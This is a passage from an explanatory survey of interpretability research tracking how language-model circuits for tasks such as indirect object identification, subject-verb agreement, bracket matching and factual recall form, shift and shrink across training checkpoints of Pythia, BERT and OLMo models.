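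### The tasks

Other researchers had already studied all four tasks in other models. Each prompt has a corrupted version, which differs in one detail and requires a different answer.

| Task | Prompt | Right answer | Change in the corrupted twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary, not John | Mary gives the drink |
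| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he, not she | a woman's name |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | 33 or higher | the first year ends in 01 |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are, not is | "key" for "keys" |

For the first two tasks, Tigges and her colleagues measured the logit difference. A logit is the model's raw score for a token, before it turns the scores into probabilities:

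LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A logit difference of 0 means the model assigns the two names equal probability, and a difference of 1 means it assigns Mary about 2.7 times the probability of John. The other two tasks have several right answers, so for those the researchers took the total probability of the right answers and subtracted that of the wrong ones.

The Pythia models tested on the four tasks had 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All but the smallest finished training with similar scores on each task, and once a model had started to learn a task, its score rarely fell by much. Larger models did not always learn faster. On indirect object identification (IOI), the fastest learners had between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, while the two largest models learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model.

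### Finding the circuits

Tigges and colleagues then looked for a circuit for each task at each of the 154 checkpoints, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They tested each circuit by running the model on the normal prompt and replacing the signals on every edge outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is enough to produce the behavior.

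Testing every edge separately would have taken far too long for so many checkpoints. They used a faster method called EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of all the edges together:

score of an edge ≈ (signal on normal prompt − signal on corrupted prompt) × average gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the result responds to a small change in that signal. The method averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted prompt and the normal one. The researchers ranked the edges by the size of their scores and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance, using no more than 5% of the edges. Such a circuit can still omit components that contribute to the task, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no definitive way to check for this.

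### How the indirect object circuit works

Kevin Wang and colleagues first mapped the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, and Tigges and her colleagues found a similar one in Pythia. In the example, the model has to work out that "John" has already appeared twice and then choose the other name. It does this in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the token just after it, using the mechanism described in the previous section. Both add the information that this name is a repeat.
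2. At the last position, S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject", here John) attend to the second "John" and pass that information on. This steers the next group of heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Copy-suppression heads attend to names that the model already expects and make the repeated one less likely.

Only the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads. The copy-suppression heads work without them.

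The circuit differs a little from model to model. The 160-million-parameter Pythia has no duplicate-token heads and relies on induction heads for the first step, while the larger models use both. The copy-suppression heads in Pythia improve performance by lowering the probability of the wrong name, whereas those in GPT-2 Small reduce it by lowering the probability of the right name.

The labels for individual heads are approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked the 160-million-parameter model's circuit, which has 14 heads in seven roles. One head, L2H6, was labeled a "previous-token head", but on 150 passages of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

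### Heads that lose their roles

The heads appeared at about the same time as the skills they support. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the models, and the greater-than skill followed immediately. Name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. This timing is probably similar across training runs, since *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that previous-token heads emerge at roughly similar checkpoints across seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia.

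But some heads did not keep their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Successor heads respond to "11" by making "12" more likely, which helps with the greater-than task. L5H9 was the main successor head, but it lost this behavior toward the end of training, just as L11H0 was gaining it. Performance held up throughout. Xu found the same kind of turnover among induction heads in OLMo and OLMoE, so the turnover isn't unique to Pythia.

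Tigges and her colleagues suggest self-repair (the hydra effect from the first section) as a possible cause but leave the question open. The original GPT-2 circuit includes "backup name movers", which take over when the main name movers are gone. These backups would let a head fade during training without the model losing the skill, but they don't explain why a particular head fades.

### Testing whether the algorithm stayed the same

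The researchers checked the algorithm only for IOI, which has the best-understood circuit of the four. They worked out the circuit at the end of training, then used path patching to compute a score for each of its three steps at earlier checkpoints:

score = effect of ablating the expected type of head / effect of ablating all heads that could act at that step

- For the last step, the score is the share of the direct effect on the logit difference that comes from name movers and copy-suppression heads.
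- For the middle step, it is the share of the effect on the name movers that comes from S-inhibition heads.
- For the first step, it is the share of the effect on the S-inhibition heads that comes from induction and duplicate-token heads.

They reclassified the heads at each checkpoint, so one head could replace another without lowering the score. The score would have dropped if the model had switched to an unfamiliar kind of head.

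The researchers tested the 160-million-parameter model at every checkpoint after the circuit had formed, and models of up to 2.8 billion parameters at about a third of their checkpoints. Scores were generally above 50%, and those for the last step were above 70%. They never shifted dramatically, even when individual heads changed roles.

This is good evidence that the finished circuit's main steps were in place for most of training, but weaker evidence that the algorithm stayed the same. The score for the last step adds together two ways of getting the right answer, copying "Mary" and suppressing "John". In a hypothetical case, name movers might account for 60% of the effect early on and copy-suppression heads for 20%, with the shares reversed later. The score would be 80% both times, even though the model had gone from mostly copying the right name to mostly suppressing the wrong one. The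 test for the first step is also lenient, since a head that affects the S-inhibition heads counts as an induction or duplicate-token head if its score for that behavior is above average and inspecting its attention supports that label.

The bigger problem is that the researchers applied the test only from the point when every type of head was present in the circuit, so it would have missed any earlier algorithm that lacked one of those types.

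### What the models do before the circuit forms

Early in training, the models go through a stage in which they prefer the wrong name. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) measured how often Pythia models score the right name above the repeated one. The 160-million-parameter model fell to 32% at step 2,000, or about 4 billion tokens, when guessing would give 50%. The models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters had similar dips, and all three later recovered to nearly 100%. The smallest model's loss on ordinary text kept improving throughout its dip, so the dip could not be detected from the loss curve.

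The dip is in the model's relative preference between the two names. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model gave "John" a probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and on almost 99% of prompts its top choice was neither name.

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that were making the answer worse. They found 21 among the model's 144 heads and replaced what each wrote at the last position with its average output on prompts where no name repeats. On new prompts, this raised the logit difference by 0.80. They also tried 200 other sets of heads with similar attention and output, and none raised it by more than 0.06 in a matched test. When they changed the name that the harmful heads read at the first "John", the heads supported the new name, so they were copying the name they read there.

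At step 2,000, the model lacked a working copy-suppression head. In the finished model, L8H9 plays this role by attending to the second "John" and lowering that name's score, and it contributes more to the right answer than any other head. L8H9 gave that position less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000 but 85% by step 3,000, when the model had begun to recover. When Dahiya and Blondin copied the finished L8H9 into the model at step 2,000 and changed nothing else, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, about a third of the way to its final value of 3.79.

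L4H6, which Tigges and her colleagues saw become a name mover at about 4 billion tokens, was one of the 21 harmful heads at that same point in training. It could be both partly because their copy score measures whether a head would copy a name if it attended fully to that name, but not which name it attends to in the prompt. A head that copies the wrong name can therefore score as well as one that copies the right name. L5H9, which later became the main successor head, was also among the 21 and wrote the wrong name most strongly. In this model, the group eventually began to help.

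At step 2,000, replacing the model's activity at the second "John" with random numbers of the same overall size raised the logit difference by 0.92. In the finished model, the same replacement lowered it by 4.13. Someone with only the early checkpoint would have concluded that the information at that position hurts the model's performance, but the finished circuit depends on it.

This is consistent with the stability that Tigges and colleagues measured after the circuit had formed, and with their warning that circuits from checkpoints with poor performance are generally not meaningful. But it limits their suggestion that an analysis extends to earlier phases of training, and it shows that claims about "early" checkpoints need to state how early. In the 160-million-parameter model, researchers analyzing the circuit at 1.4% of training would have found copying without suppression, but by 2.1%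 the suppressing head was already active.

Checking that the model can do the task may not be a sufficient safeguard. On the greater-than task, the 410-million-parameter model had 55% accuracy at step 1,000, slightly above chance. Replacing its activity at the last two digits of the starting year with activity from a prompt with a different year improved its score at step 1,000 but lowered it substantially at the end of training.

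### Overlap and circuit size

Tigges and her colleagues also compared the circuits' components directly, using Jaccard overlap. Circuits were generally steadier in larger models and fluctuated more in the two smallest. The gendered-pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. Overlap with the final circuit rose during training but fluctuated between checkpoints. The curve was smoother when they compared edges weighted by importance, which suggests that many of the components that came and went were minor.

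Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.72 for both IOI and agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for pronouns. These figures are rough because they come from only six model sizes. During training, circuit size stayed steady in some cases and varied widely in others, with no clear pattern by task or model.

Some of this movement probably comes from the method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested how much EAP-IG's circuits depend on the choice of prompts. They ran the method on four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same pool, without changing the model, and got different circuits. With a modified way of scoring the edges, the circuits were at least as consistent as before. Tigges and her colleagues used fewer prompts, 70 for IOI and pronouns and 200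 for the other two tasks. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint would keep differences between samples out of the comparison, but the circuit would then partly reflect those particular prompts.

A better method would not remove the problem entirely. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that an edge's importance in GPT-2 Small varies from prompt to prompt even when its causal effect is measured exactly rather than estimated. It also raises the possibility that some edges form a stable core while others change, which would fit the smoother curve for weighted overlap.

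The circuit found also depends heavily on the method used. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, a slower method that tests edges by intervening on them, on the same task and the same Pythia models. The Jaccard overlap between their circuits was 0.60 in the 70-million-parameter model and 0.28 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. If an early circuit and a late one were found with different methods, an overlap of 0.3 would therefore be little evidence that the circuit had changed during training.

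Wu and colleagues found that the 160-million-parameter Pythia uses different circuits for different sentence templates on IOI, agreement and greater-than. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for two groups of agreement templates shared almost no edges. An "IOI circuit" is therefore an average over the templates tested, and its stability during training does not show that the model handles a new wording the same way.

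Different examples of a task may rely less on the same components as training continues. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured this overlap for several tasks at ten checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The overlap was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion. A circuit from an early checkpoint may therefore look more unified than the one the finished model uses.

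### One family and simple tasks

Tigges and colleagues list as a limitation that they studied only Pythia models, which share the same architecture and training data. They also point out that the shared data could explain why models of different sizes learn the tasks at similar times, if models learn the most frequently useful skills first.

Some evidence comes from other runs, but it mostly concerns the stage before the circuit forms. Dahiya and Blondin tested nine of the *PolyPythias* runs, which differ in their seed, data order or starting weights. All nine went through a period of preferring the wrong name, so the dip does not depend on one order of the data. Two GPT-2 models and OLMo 1B showed a similar reversal, in which disrupting information about the repeated name helped early in training and hurt at the end. Dahiya and Blondin did not establish that these models use the same heads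 or the same mechanism as Pythia, and the reversal is not evidence about whether the three-step algorithm stays stable once it exists.

The evidence is also thinner for the other three tasks. The researchers briefly checked that the greater-than circuit resembled the known one, but they did not track its algorithm. The pronoun and agreement circuits rely mainly on MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time, so scores for types of attention head say little about them. (Finer-grained work on agreement is the subject of the next section.)

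Tigges and her colleagues chose tasks that even small models can learn, which let them compare circuits across model sizes and through most of training. This choice also explains why the models ended with such similar scores. The researchers think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of algorithms, would show different trends.

For some harder tasks, there is almost no circuit to study early in training. In the OLMo 2 model, accuracy on addition stayed near chance through most of the main pretraining, then rose from 2% to 37% during annealing on about 51 billion tokens of selected data. Accuracy on a multiple-choice task about copying colors rose from 38% to 98%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* attributes the jumps to the selected data, which probably resembled the tasks more than ordinary web text does. At the annealed checkpoints, removing the top 30% of components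 for the color task cut accuracy to 28–30%, compared with 38–63% for removing random components. The same test could show very little before annealing because the model performed so poorly.

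## Subject-verb agreement, a circuit that shrinks after the skill is learned

Tigges and colleagues studied four tasks, including subject-verb agreement, such as "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They treated the MLP in each layer as a single unit, although the agreement circuit relies mainly on MLPs. A finer analysis from October 2026 tracked the individual neurons inside the MLPs and found that the circuit keeps changing long after the model has learned the skill.

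### Syntactic attention in BERT

Grammatical structure can form as abruptly as induction heads do. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained copies of BERT with three different seeds. BERT is an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. (Naomi Saphra, who wrote *Interpretability Creationism*, is a co-author.)

Some attention heads in BERT each specialize in one grammatical relation. In "builds ugly nests", one head may link "ugly" to "nests" and another may link "nests" to "builds". To measure this syntactic attention, the researchers treated each head's strongest link from a word as a prediction of the word's grammatical parent. They kept the most accurate head for each relation and calculated the share of correct predictions over 1,000 newspaper documents. To measure grammatical ability, they used BLiMP, a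 benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it scores the acceptable sentence higher.

The training loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this drop and then leveled off. BLiMP accuracy jumped only after that, while the loss was still falling. A checkpoint saved between the two jumps would therefore contain the specialized heads but have little of the grammatical ability that BLiMP measures.

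To test whether the ability depends on the heads, Chen and her colleagues added a term to the training objective:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ γ(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Here γ is the strongest attention that any head gives to the link between two grammatically related words, and the sum covers all such pairs in the text. A positive λ penalizes syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were:

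| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

Suppression throughout training prevented the jump in grammatical ability. Promoting syntactic attention raised the loss even more but left BLiMP accuracy unchanged (last row), which helps rule out the explanation that the penalty simply made a worse model. Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention "necessary" for grammatical ability, but this is too strong, because the suppressed model kept about 70% of the normal margin over chance (0.5). The researchers acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it would have learned, and that the penalty may have acted on something closely associated with syntactic attention.

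Briefly suppressing syntactic attention helped slightly, though the advantage faded with longer training. Without syntactic attention, BERT began to rely on more distant context at around step 6,000. When the researchers kept the penalty on well past that point, syntactic attention never rose sharply, even after they removed the penalty. Early learning can therefore limit what a model learns later.

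Comparing finished models would not have shown the connection. Across 25 BERT models with different seeds, syntactic attention did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy. Perhaps grammatical ability only requires syntactic attention above some threshold, which all the finished models had passed. Consistent with this, in the models trained to have more syntactic attention, grammatical ability jumped while that attention was still rising.

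These experiments show how the skill begins, but not whether the same heads continue to support it. The attention score uses the best head for each relation, so it could stay level even if a different head became the best one.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed individual heads and neurons in Pythia 1B and in ten runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, nine of them from *PolyPythias*. The prompts were phrases like "The guard near the doctors", each paired with a phrase that differs only in the subject's number ("The guards near the doctors"). The researchers used 400 pairs to find components and 192 others to test them.

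Their basic measure is the agreement gap, the average of

*G* = log [P(verb form that fits the original) / P(verb form that fits the twin)]

In the finished Pythia 1B, *G* is +3.48 on the original sentences, which makes the right form about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. On the twins it is −3.48, since the other form is now correct. A component, or a group of components, then gets two scores:

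necessity = (*G* on original − *G* after ablation) / *G* on original

sufficiency = (*G* on original − *G* after swap) / (*G* on original − *G* on twin)

To test whether a component is necessary, the researchers replace its activity with its average over many sentences, which removes the information about this particular subject. To test whether it is sufficient, they replace its activity with its activity on the twin sentence. The component is 100% sufficient if this replacement alone makes the model choose the twin's verb as strongly as the twin sentence itself does.

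For example, ablating head L13H7 in the finished Pythia 1B lowers the gap from 3.48 to 1.15, so its necessity is (3.48 − 1.15) / 3.48, or 67%. Swapping in its activity from the twin sentence moves the gap to −1.25, so its sufficiency is (3.48 + 1.25) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 68%.

Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons in each of its 16 MLPs, so testing every neuron this way would be slow. Yao and her colleagues first ranked the neurons by a quick estimate, multiplying each neuron's activity by the gradient of the agreement gap. They then intervened on the top-ranked neurons together and looked for the smallest group that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. They tested group sizes in powers of two and interpolated between them, so the counts below are approximate. The counts cover only activity at the subject noun.

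### The number of neurons falls

The models learned agreement quickly. The researchers counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both sentences, so a model that always prefers singular verbs scores zero. Up to step 512, the models almost always preferred singular verbs, and none reached 2% accuracy. By step 2,000, or 1.4% of training, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9%, which fell to 91.7% by the end of training. Pythia 1B fell from 99.0% to 94.8%.

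The small decline seems to come from sentences where the other noun differs in number from the subject. The average agreement gap did not shrink, so the model's overall preference for the right verb was as strong as before. Its behavior changed little after step 2,000.

Meanwhile, the number of neurons needed to reach 50% on both scores fell sharply:

| Model | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
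|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia 410M, median of eight runs | 473 | 154 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Pythia 410M, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| Pythia 410M, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

Seeds 3 and 4 had unusual training runs, discussed below. Some of the other eight did not follow the median closely. Seed 5 still needed 178 neurons at step 18,000, and the counts for seeds 2 and 9 roughly doubled between step 18,000 and the end of training, though they stayed far below their starting values.

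The interpolation may partly explain a change from 21 to 41 neurons, but a drop from 555 to 31 is much too large for that. Another measurement also suggests that the circuit shrank. At step 2,000, the top 16 neurons provided only 12% of the necessity and 18% of the sufficiency that 1,024 neurons could add to the main heads. By the end, the top 16 provided 52% and 65%. The decline also appeared at thresholds of 30% and 70%, except that Pythia 1B's count at 70% rose again at the last checkpoint. Yao and her colleagues think it rose because the finished model relies more on neurons at the end of the prompt, which the count leaves out.

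Most of the neurons in the later circuits had already been in the earlier ones. In Pythia 1B, all 21 neurons in the circuit at step 18,000 had been among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final circuit. In the smaller models, the researchers compared the neurons that appeared at every checkpoint after step 8,000 with each run's smallest circuit. The median overlap was 85%.

More of the circuit's neurons were replaced before that. In Pythia 1B, 70 of the 83 neurons at step 5,000 (84%) had been in the circuit at step 2,000, but in the 410M runs the share was between 33% and 76%. Even 33% is far above chance, because a circuit of a few hundred neurons is a tiny fraction of the model.

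In Pythia 1B, the earlier circuit contained 84% of the neurons in the later one, but the Jaccard overlap between the two was only 0.12, because the earlier circuit also contained 485 neurons that soon dropped out. A researcher with only the early list would have had most of the later circuit's neurons, but could not have told which of the 555 would last.

### A different head takes over

The subject's number has to reach the end of the prompt, where the model chooses the verb, and attention heads carry it there. The next table gives the smaller of each head's necessity and sufficiency in Pythia 1B:

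| Head | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L15H7 | 49.4% | 51.2% | 42.8% | 24.5% | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| L15H2 | 30.7% | 24.2% | 18.0% | 15.1% | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| L13H7 | under 3.5% | 11.5% | 21.6% | 41.1% | 54.9% | 67.1% |

At step 2,000, L15H7 appeared to be the head most responsible for agreement, and L13H7 was not in the top five. By step 18,000 (13% of training), L13H7 ranked first.

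The leading head changed in six of the ten 410M runs and stayed the same in four. Among the six, the new leading head was in an earlier layer in three runs, as in Pythia 1B, in a later layer in two, and in the same layer in one. Yao and colleagues found no predictable pattern.

None of the 11 models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. This overstates the turnover, because the third head often matters little. In the finished Pythia 1B it scores 6.4%, so a small change could move another head into third place. Changes in the leading head are better evidence, and the head that led at step 2,000 had roughly even odds of still leading at the end.

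In Pythia 1B, the researchers also traced how the neurons connect to the heads. They changed a neuron's activity and measured the effect on the verb, then repeated the test while holding one head's signal fixed. Any effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the important neurons acted mainly through L15H7. Later, many acted through both heads, and by the end most acted through L13H7.

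The neurons may have been more stable than the heads because a neuron at the subject noun writes to the channel that all layers share, where any later head can read its output. When L13H7 took over, it could use information that the neurons were already providing.

The path of the number information also changed, which the list of heads does not show. L15H7 took the subject's number almost entirely from the subject noun, but L13H7 increasingly took it from the preposition as well, so some of the information passed through the preposition first. The preposition's signal had about a twentieth of the effect of the subject's signal at step 8,000 and about half at the end of training.

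### The finished circuit

Yao and her colleagues then built the smallest circuit they could for the finished Pythia 1B. It has 18 neurons and one attention head, and it works in three steps:

1. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond to plural nouns at the subject position. They are nearly inactive for singular nouns and for words that aren't nouns.
2. L13H7 carries the subject's number to the end of the prompt.
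3. Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the verb. Three favor the correct form and five work against it.

Ablating all five opposing neurons together would improve the model, widening the agreement gap by about 25%. The researchers kept them because they are an active part of what the model does.

The circuit is 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. The same head with all the neurons in those layers, roughly 6,000 times as many, is 83% necessary and 88% sufficient. Almost all of L13H7's contribution lies along a single direction in its 256-dimensional output.

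The circuit also works on prompts that the researchers didn't use to find it. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient. It did about as well with new nouns and verbs, and with relative clauses between the subject and the verb. But adding an adverb at the end of the prompt, as in "The guard near the doctors often", cut its sufficiency to 42%. The neurons that adjust the verb may be specific to prompts that end in a noun.

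The researchers assembled this circuit partly by hand, starting from 21 promising neurons and removing three that made little difference. They don't claim it is the model's complete mechanism. L15H2 still carries some of the signal, and they excluded the first layer's MLP, which may determine whether the noun is plural. They built no equally detailed circuit for step 2,000, so it is unclear whether the early neurons had the same roles. The broad outline is the same early and late in training, with neurons registering grammatical number at the subject and a few late heads carrying it to the verb.

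The reason the circuit shrinks is also unknown. Yao and her colleagues suggest that the early circuit forms from whatever features happen to be useful and then acts as a scaffold for a more specialized one. They compare this with small networks that replace a memorized solution with a general one. They have not tested the idea, for instance by interfering with the early neurons during training.

### Loss spikes can replace the circuit

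In seeds 3 and 4, the neuron count rose sharply at a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss. *PolyPythias* had already identified these seeds as the only outliers in final accuracy among its runs, and they were also the only ones with loss spikes.

Seed 3 had its spike at around step 83,000. It could still do agreement afterward, but none of the 12 neurons in its circuit at step 50,000 were in the final circuit of 30. The circuit's neuron count had started to fall again by the end. Seed 4 had its spike at around step 123,000 and lost much of the skill. It relearned agreement in the remaining 20,000 steps using 255 neurons, only one of which was in its earlier circuit of 35.

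In seed 2, the count also rose late in training, from 23 to 48, but all 23 of the earlier neurons remained. In seed 3, the spikes replaced nearly all of the earlier neurons. Two runs are too few to show how common this is, but a researcher who plans to rely on an earlier analysis can easily check the loss curve for spikes. Checking that the model still has the skill is not enough, as seed 3 shows.

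### A bracket-matching circuit also shrinks

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a similar consolidation in Pythia 1B on a different task, predicting the next closing bracket in a string of nested brackets. After "( [ ] [", for example, the next closing bracket must be "]", because the last bracket still open is "[". As with agreement, the model has to find the matching item and ignore similar ones in between.

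Pythia 1B learns this only partly. With four types of bracket, the fully trained model's top prediction is the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually allowed at that point. When it has to choose among the four closing brackets, it is right 86% of the time.

To trace the circuit, the researchers used strings with two types of bracket. They ablated the model's 144 components, each a whole attention head or a whole MLP, and restored them one at a time until they had recovered 80% of the normal logit difference between the correct closing bracket and a wrong one.

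| Step | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components needed | 24 | 22 | 16 | 17 | 13 |

The bracket result is weaker evidence than the agreement result that circuits shrink after learning, because the model was still improving at brackets during much of this period. Restoring components one at a time may not find the smallest possible circuit, so the difference between 16 and 17 components means little.

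Some heads switched between helping and harming during training. At step 1,000, removing L7H4 lowered the logit difference by 0.28, so the head was helping. It was harmful at step 3,000, helpful again at step 5,000, and harmful at step 32,000, when removing it raised the difference by 0.24. L7H5 helped at step 3,000 and was slightly harmful by step 32,000. L7H2 did almost nothing at step 1,000 but helped at every later checkpoint compared, including the last. In the finished model, the harm from L7H4 and L7H5 is small, at 0.05 and 0.03.

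Ji and colleagues also found a group of heads that someone testing one head at a time would have missed at step 32,000 but found in the finished model. At that step, removing all eight heads in the first layer together lowered the logit difference by 2.80, but the effects of removing them one at a time added up to just 0.08, presumably because the others compensated. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the separate effects added up to 1.33.

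The paper's main subject is singular learning theory, which describes a trained model by how far its weights can move before its predictions change. The more a component matters to a task, the more small changes to its weights should affect the predictions. The researchers measured this sensitivity for every component at all 154 checkpoints and compared it with the effect of ablating the component. Changes in the two measures from one checkpoint to the next had a median correlation of 0.51.

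Researchers could eventually use a measure like this to detect when a circuit is reorganizing without mapping it again. But much of the correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weak evidence about any particular head. Across components of the finished model, a closely related measure had a correlation of 0.64 with the effect of ablation on the artificial strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

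### Why coarse and fine analyses disagree

An analysis that treats each MLP as one unit misses most of what Yao and her colleagues found. The 18 neurons in their final circuit belong to nine of the model's 16 MLPs. If a circuit shrinks from 555 neurons to 31 but keeps some in most layers, it may look the same throughout when drawn with whole MLPs. This is probably part of why Tigges and colleagues saw no clear trend in circuit size.

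Coarse measurements can even stay flat while a model learns the skill. Dahiya and Blondin tested agreement by replacing all the activity at the distracting noun ("cabinet" in the earlier example) with activity from a control prompt. The effect was +0.020 at step 256 and +0.022 at the end of training, yet none of the models that Yao and her colleagues studied could do agreement at step 256. The measurement is accurate, but it reflects the influence of the distracting noun and almost nothing about how the model uses the subject.

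But finer analysis doesn't always find more change. In Pythia 1B, the neurons at the subject lasted better than the head that carried their signal, although a head is a much larger unit. The bracket circuit shrank even when the researchers counted whole heads and MLPs.

Comparing circuits edge by edge can also exaggerate change. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted agreement circuits from five Pythia models, using common words in some prompts and rare words in others. The circuits contained different edges, but a circuit found with one set of words generally worked on the others. A core of shared edges recovered nearly all of the accuracy. When several paths through a model can do the same job, small differences in the data can determine which paths the extraction method keeps, so two circuits can look different even though the model's computation is the same.

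The way researchers test a circuit can hide such differences. Some tests keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. On a copying task, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own edges. An early circuit and a late one could both pass the looser test even if neither one's edges were enough to do the task.

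The change of heads in Pythia 1B is unlikely to be this kind of artifact, because the evidence doesn't depend on which edges a method selected. Yao and her colleagues intervened on L15H7 at each checkpoint with the same kind of prompts, and its effect fell from about half of the agreement signal to 4%. L15H7 might still be a backup that becomes active when L13H7 fails, but only a partial one, since removing L13H7 from the fully trained model eliminates two thirds of the agreement gap.

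## Factual recall in OLMo-7B

A model can match a verb to its subject using general rules of grammar, but to complete "Canada has the capital city of" it needs a specific fact stored in its weights. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi et al., 2025) tracks the components involved in factual recall across OLMo-7B's pretraining. The model has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one MLP, which the paper calls a feed-forward network.

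### The facts and the checkpoints

The researchers tested 160 facts from ten relations. Each relation had one sentence template and 12 to 20 facts. Seven relations form the location group, which covers capitals, company headquarters and landmarks, but also a few non-locations such as an athlete's sport. In the other three, the answer is a name: a book's author, a film's director or a company's head.

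They kept only facts that the finished model gets right with a probability above 75%. This ensures that the finished model has a mechanism to study, but it also excludes facts that the model could recall early in training and later lost.

Hakimi and colleagues examined 40 checkpoints, one every 5,000 steps from 20 billion to 838 billion tokens, and the finished model. Accuracy first reached 80% at 104 billion tokens for the location group and at 293 billion for the name group. They suggest that names are harder because there are more prominent people than prominent places to choose from. A simpler possible reason is that entities in the name group appear less often in the text collection they searched, about 2,000 times on average by their own count, compared with about 92,000 for the location group.

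### How a component gets its role

Path patching at 40 checkpoints of a model this size would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used information flow routes, which require less. This method starts at the predicted token and works backward through the model, keeping only connections whose estimated contribution exceeds a cutoff. The remaining components form the circuit for that token. The method doesn't ablate anything, so it shows which components contribute to a prediction but not how removing them would affect the model.

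Each component then gets a score for each of four roles:

score = average over facts of (tokens where the component is in the circuit / tokens counted)

| Role | Tokens counted | Facts averaged |
|---|---|---|
| General | the whole sentence | all 160 |
| Entity | the subject and the answer | all 160 |
| Relation-answer | the answer | those of one relation |
| Fact-answer | the answer | one fact |

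A head qualifies for a role if its score for that role is above 0.1, and it is classified under the broadest role it qualifies for. For example, a head that often helps produce the answer to capital-city prompts but rarely contributes on other prompts is a relation-answer head. Heads that qualify for no role count as inactive. The cutoff for MLPs is 0.9 because every MLP contributes to the answers.

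### General heads first, specialized heads later

After 20 billion tokens of training, 113 of the 1,024 heads were active, and 94 of those were general. In the finished model, 423 were active and 233 were general. The two answer roles together grew from 19 heads to 177. General heads fell from 83% of active heads to 55%, but their number more than doubled, so specialized heads were added to the general ones rather than replacing them.

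Heads also changed roles after the model had become reliable. Many inactive heads took on a fact-answer role and many fact-answer heads became inactive again, while others moved to broader roles. Layers 10 to 18 had fewer of these switches than the early and late layers. The name relations were a partial exception, because more heads in those layers switched between the relation-answer and fact-answer roles.

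### An overlap of 0.2

Hakimi and colleagues report that the fact-answer heads in the finished model have a Jaccard overlap of only 0.2 with those in "the checkpoint just before the final model". Taken at face value, this would mean that the model was still replacing most of these heads at the very end of training.

The earlier checkpoint, the last of the 40 the researchers selected, is at 838 billion tokens. They put the finished model at 2,731 billion tokens, while Ai2's model card, *OLMo 7B 0424 hf*, gives 2.05 trillion. Either way, at least 1.2 trillion tokens separate the two, more than half of the training run. The gap also includes annealing. According to *OLMo 1.7 7B hf*, a card for the same model under an earlier name, the developers switched to a different data mix for this stage, 50 billion tokens that included all the available Wikipedia text. That change could easily affect how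 the model recalls facts.

The 0.2 is therefore no measure of how fast heads change late in training. The paper has better evidence on speed, in the share of components that kept their role from one checkpoint to the next, usually 5,000 steps later:

| Role | Attention heads | MLPs |
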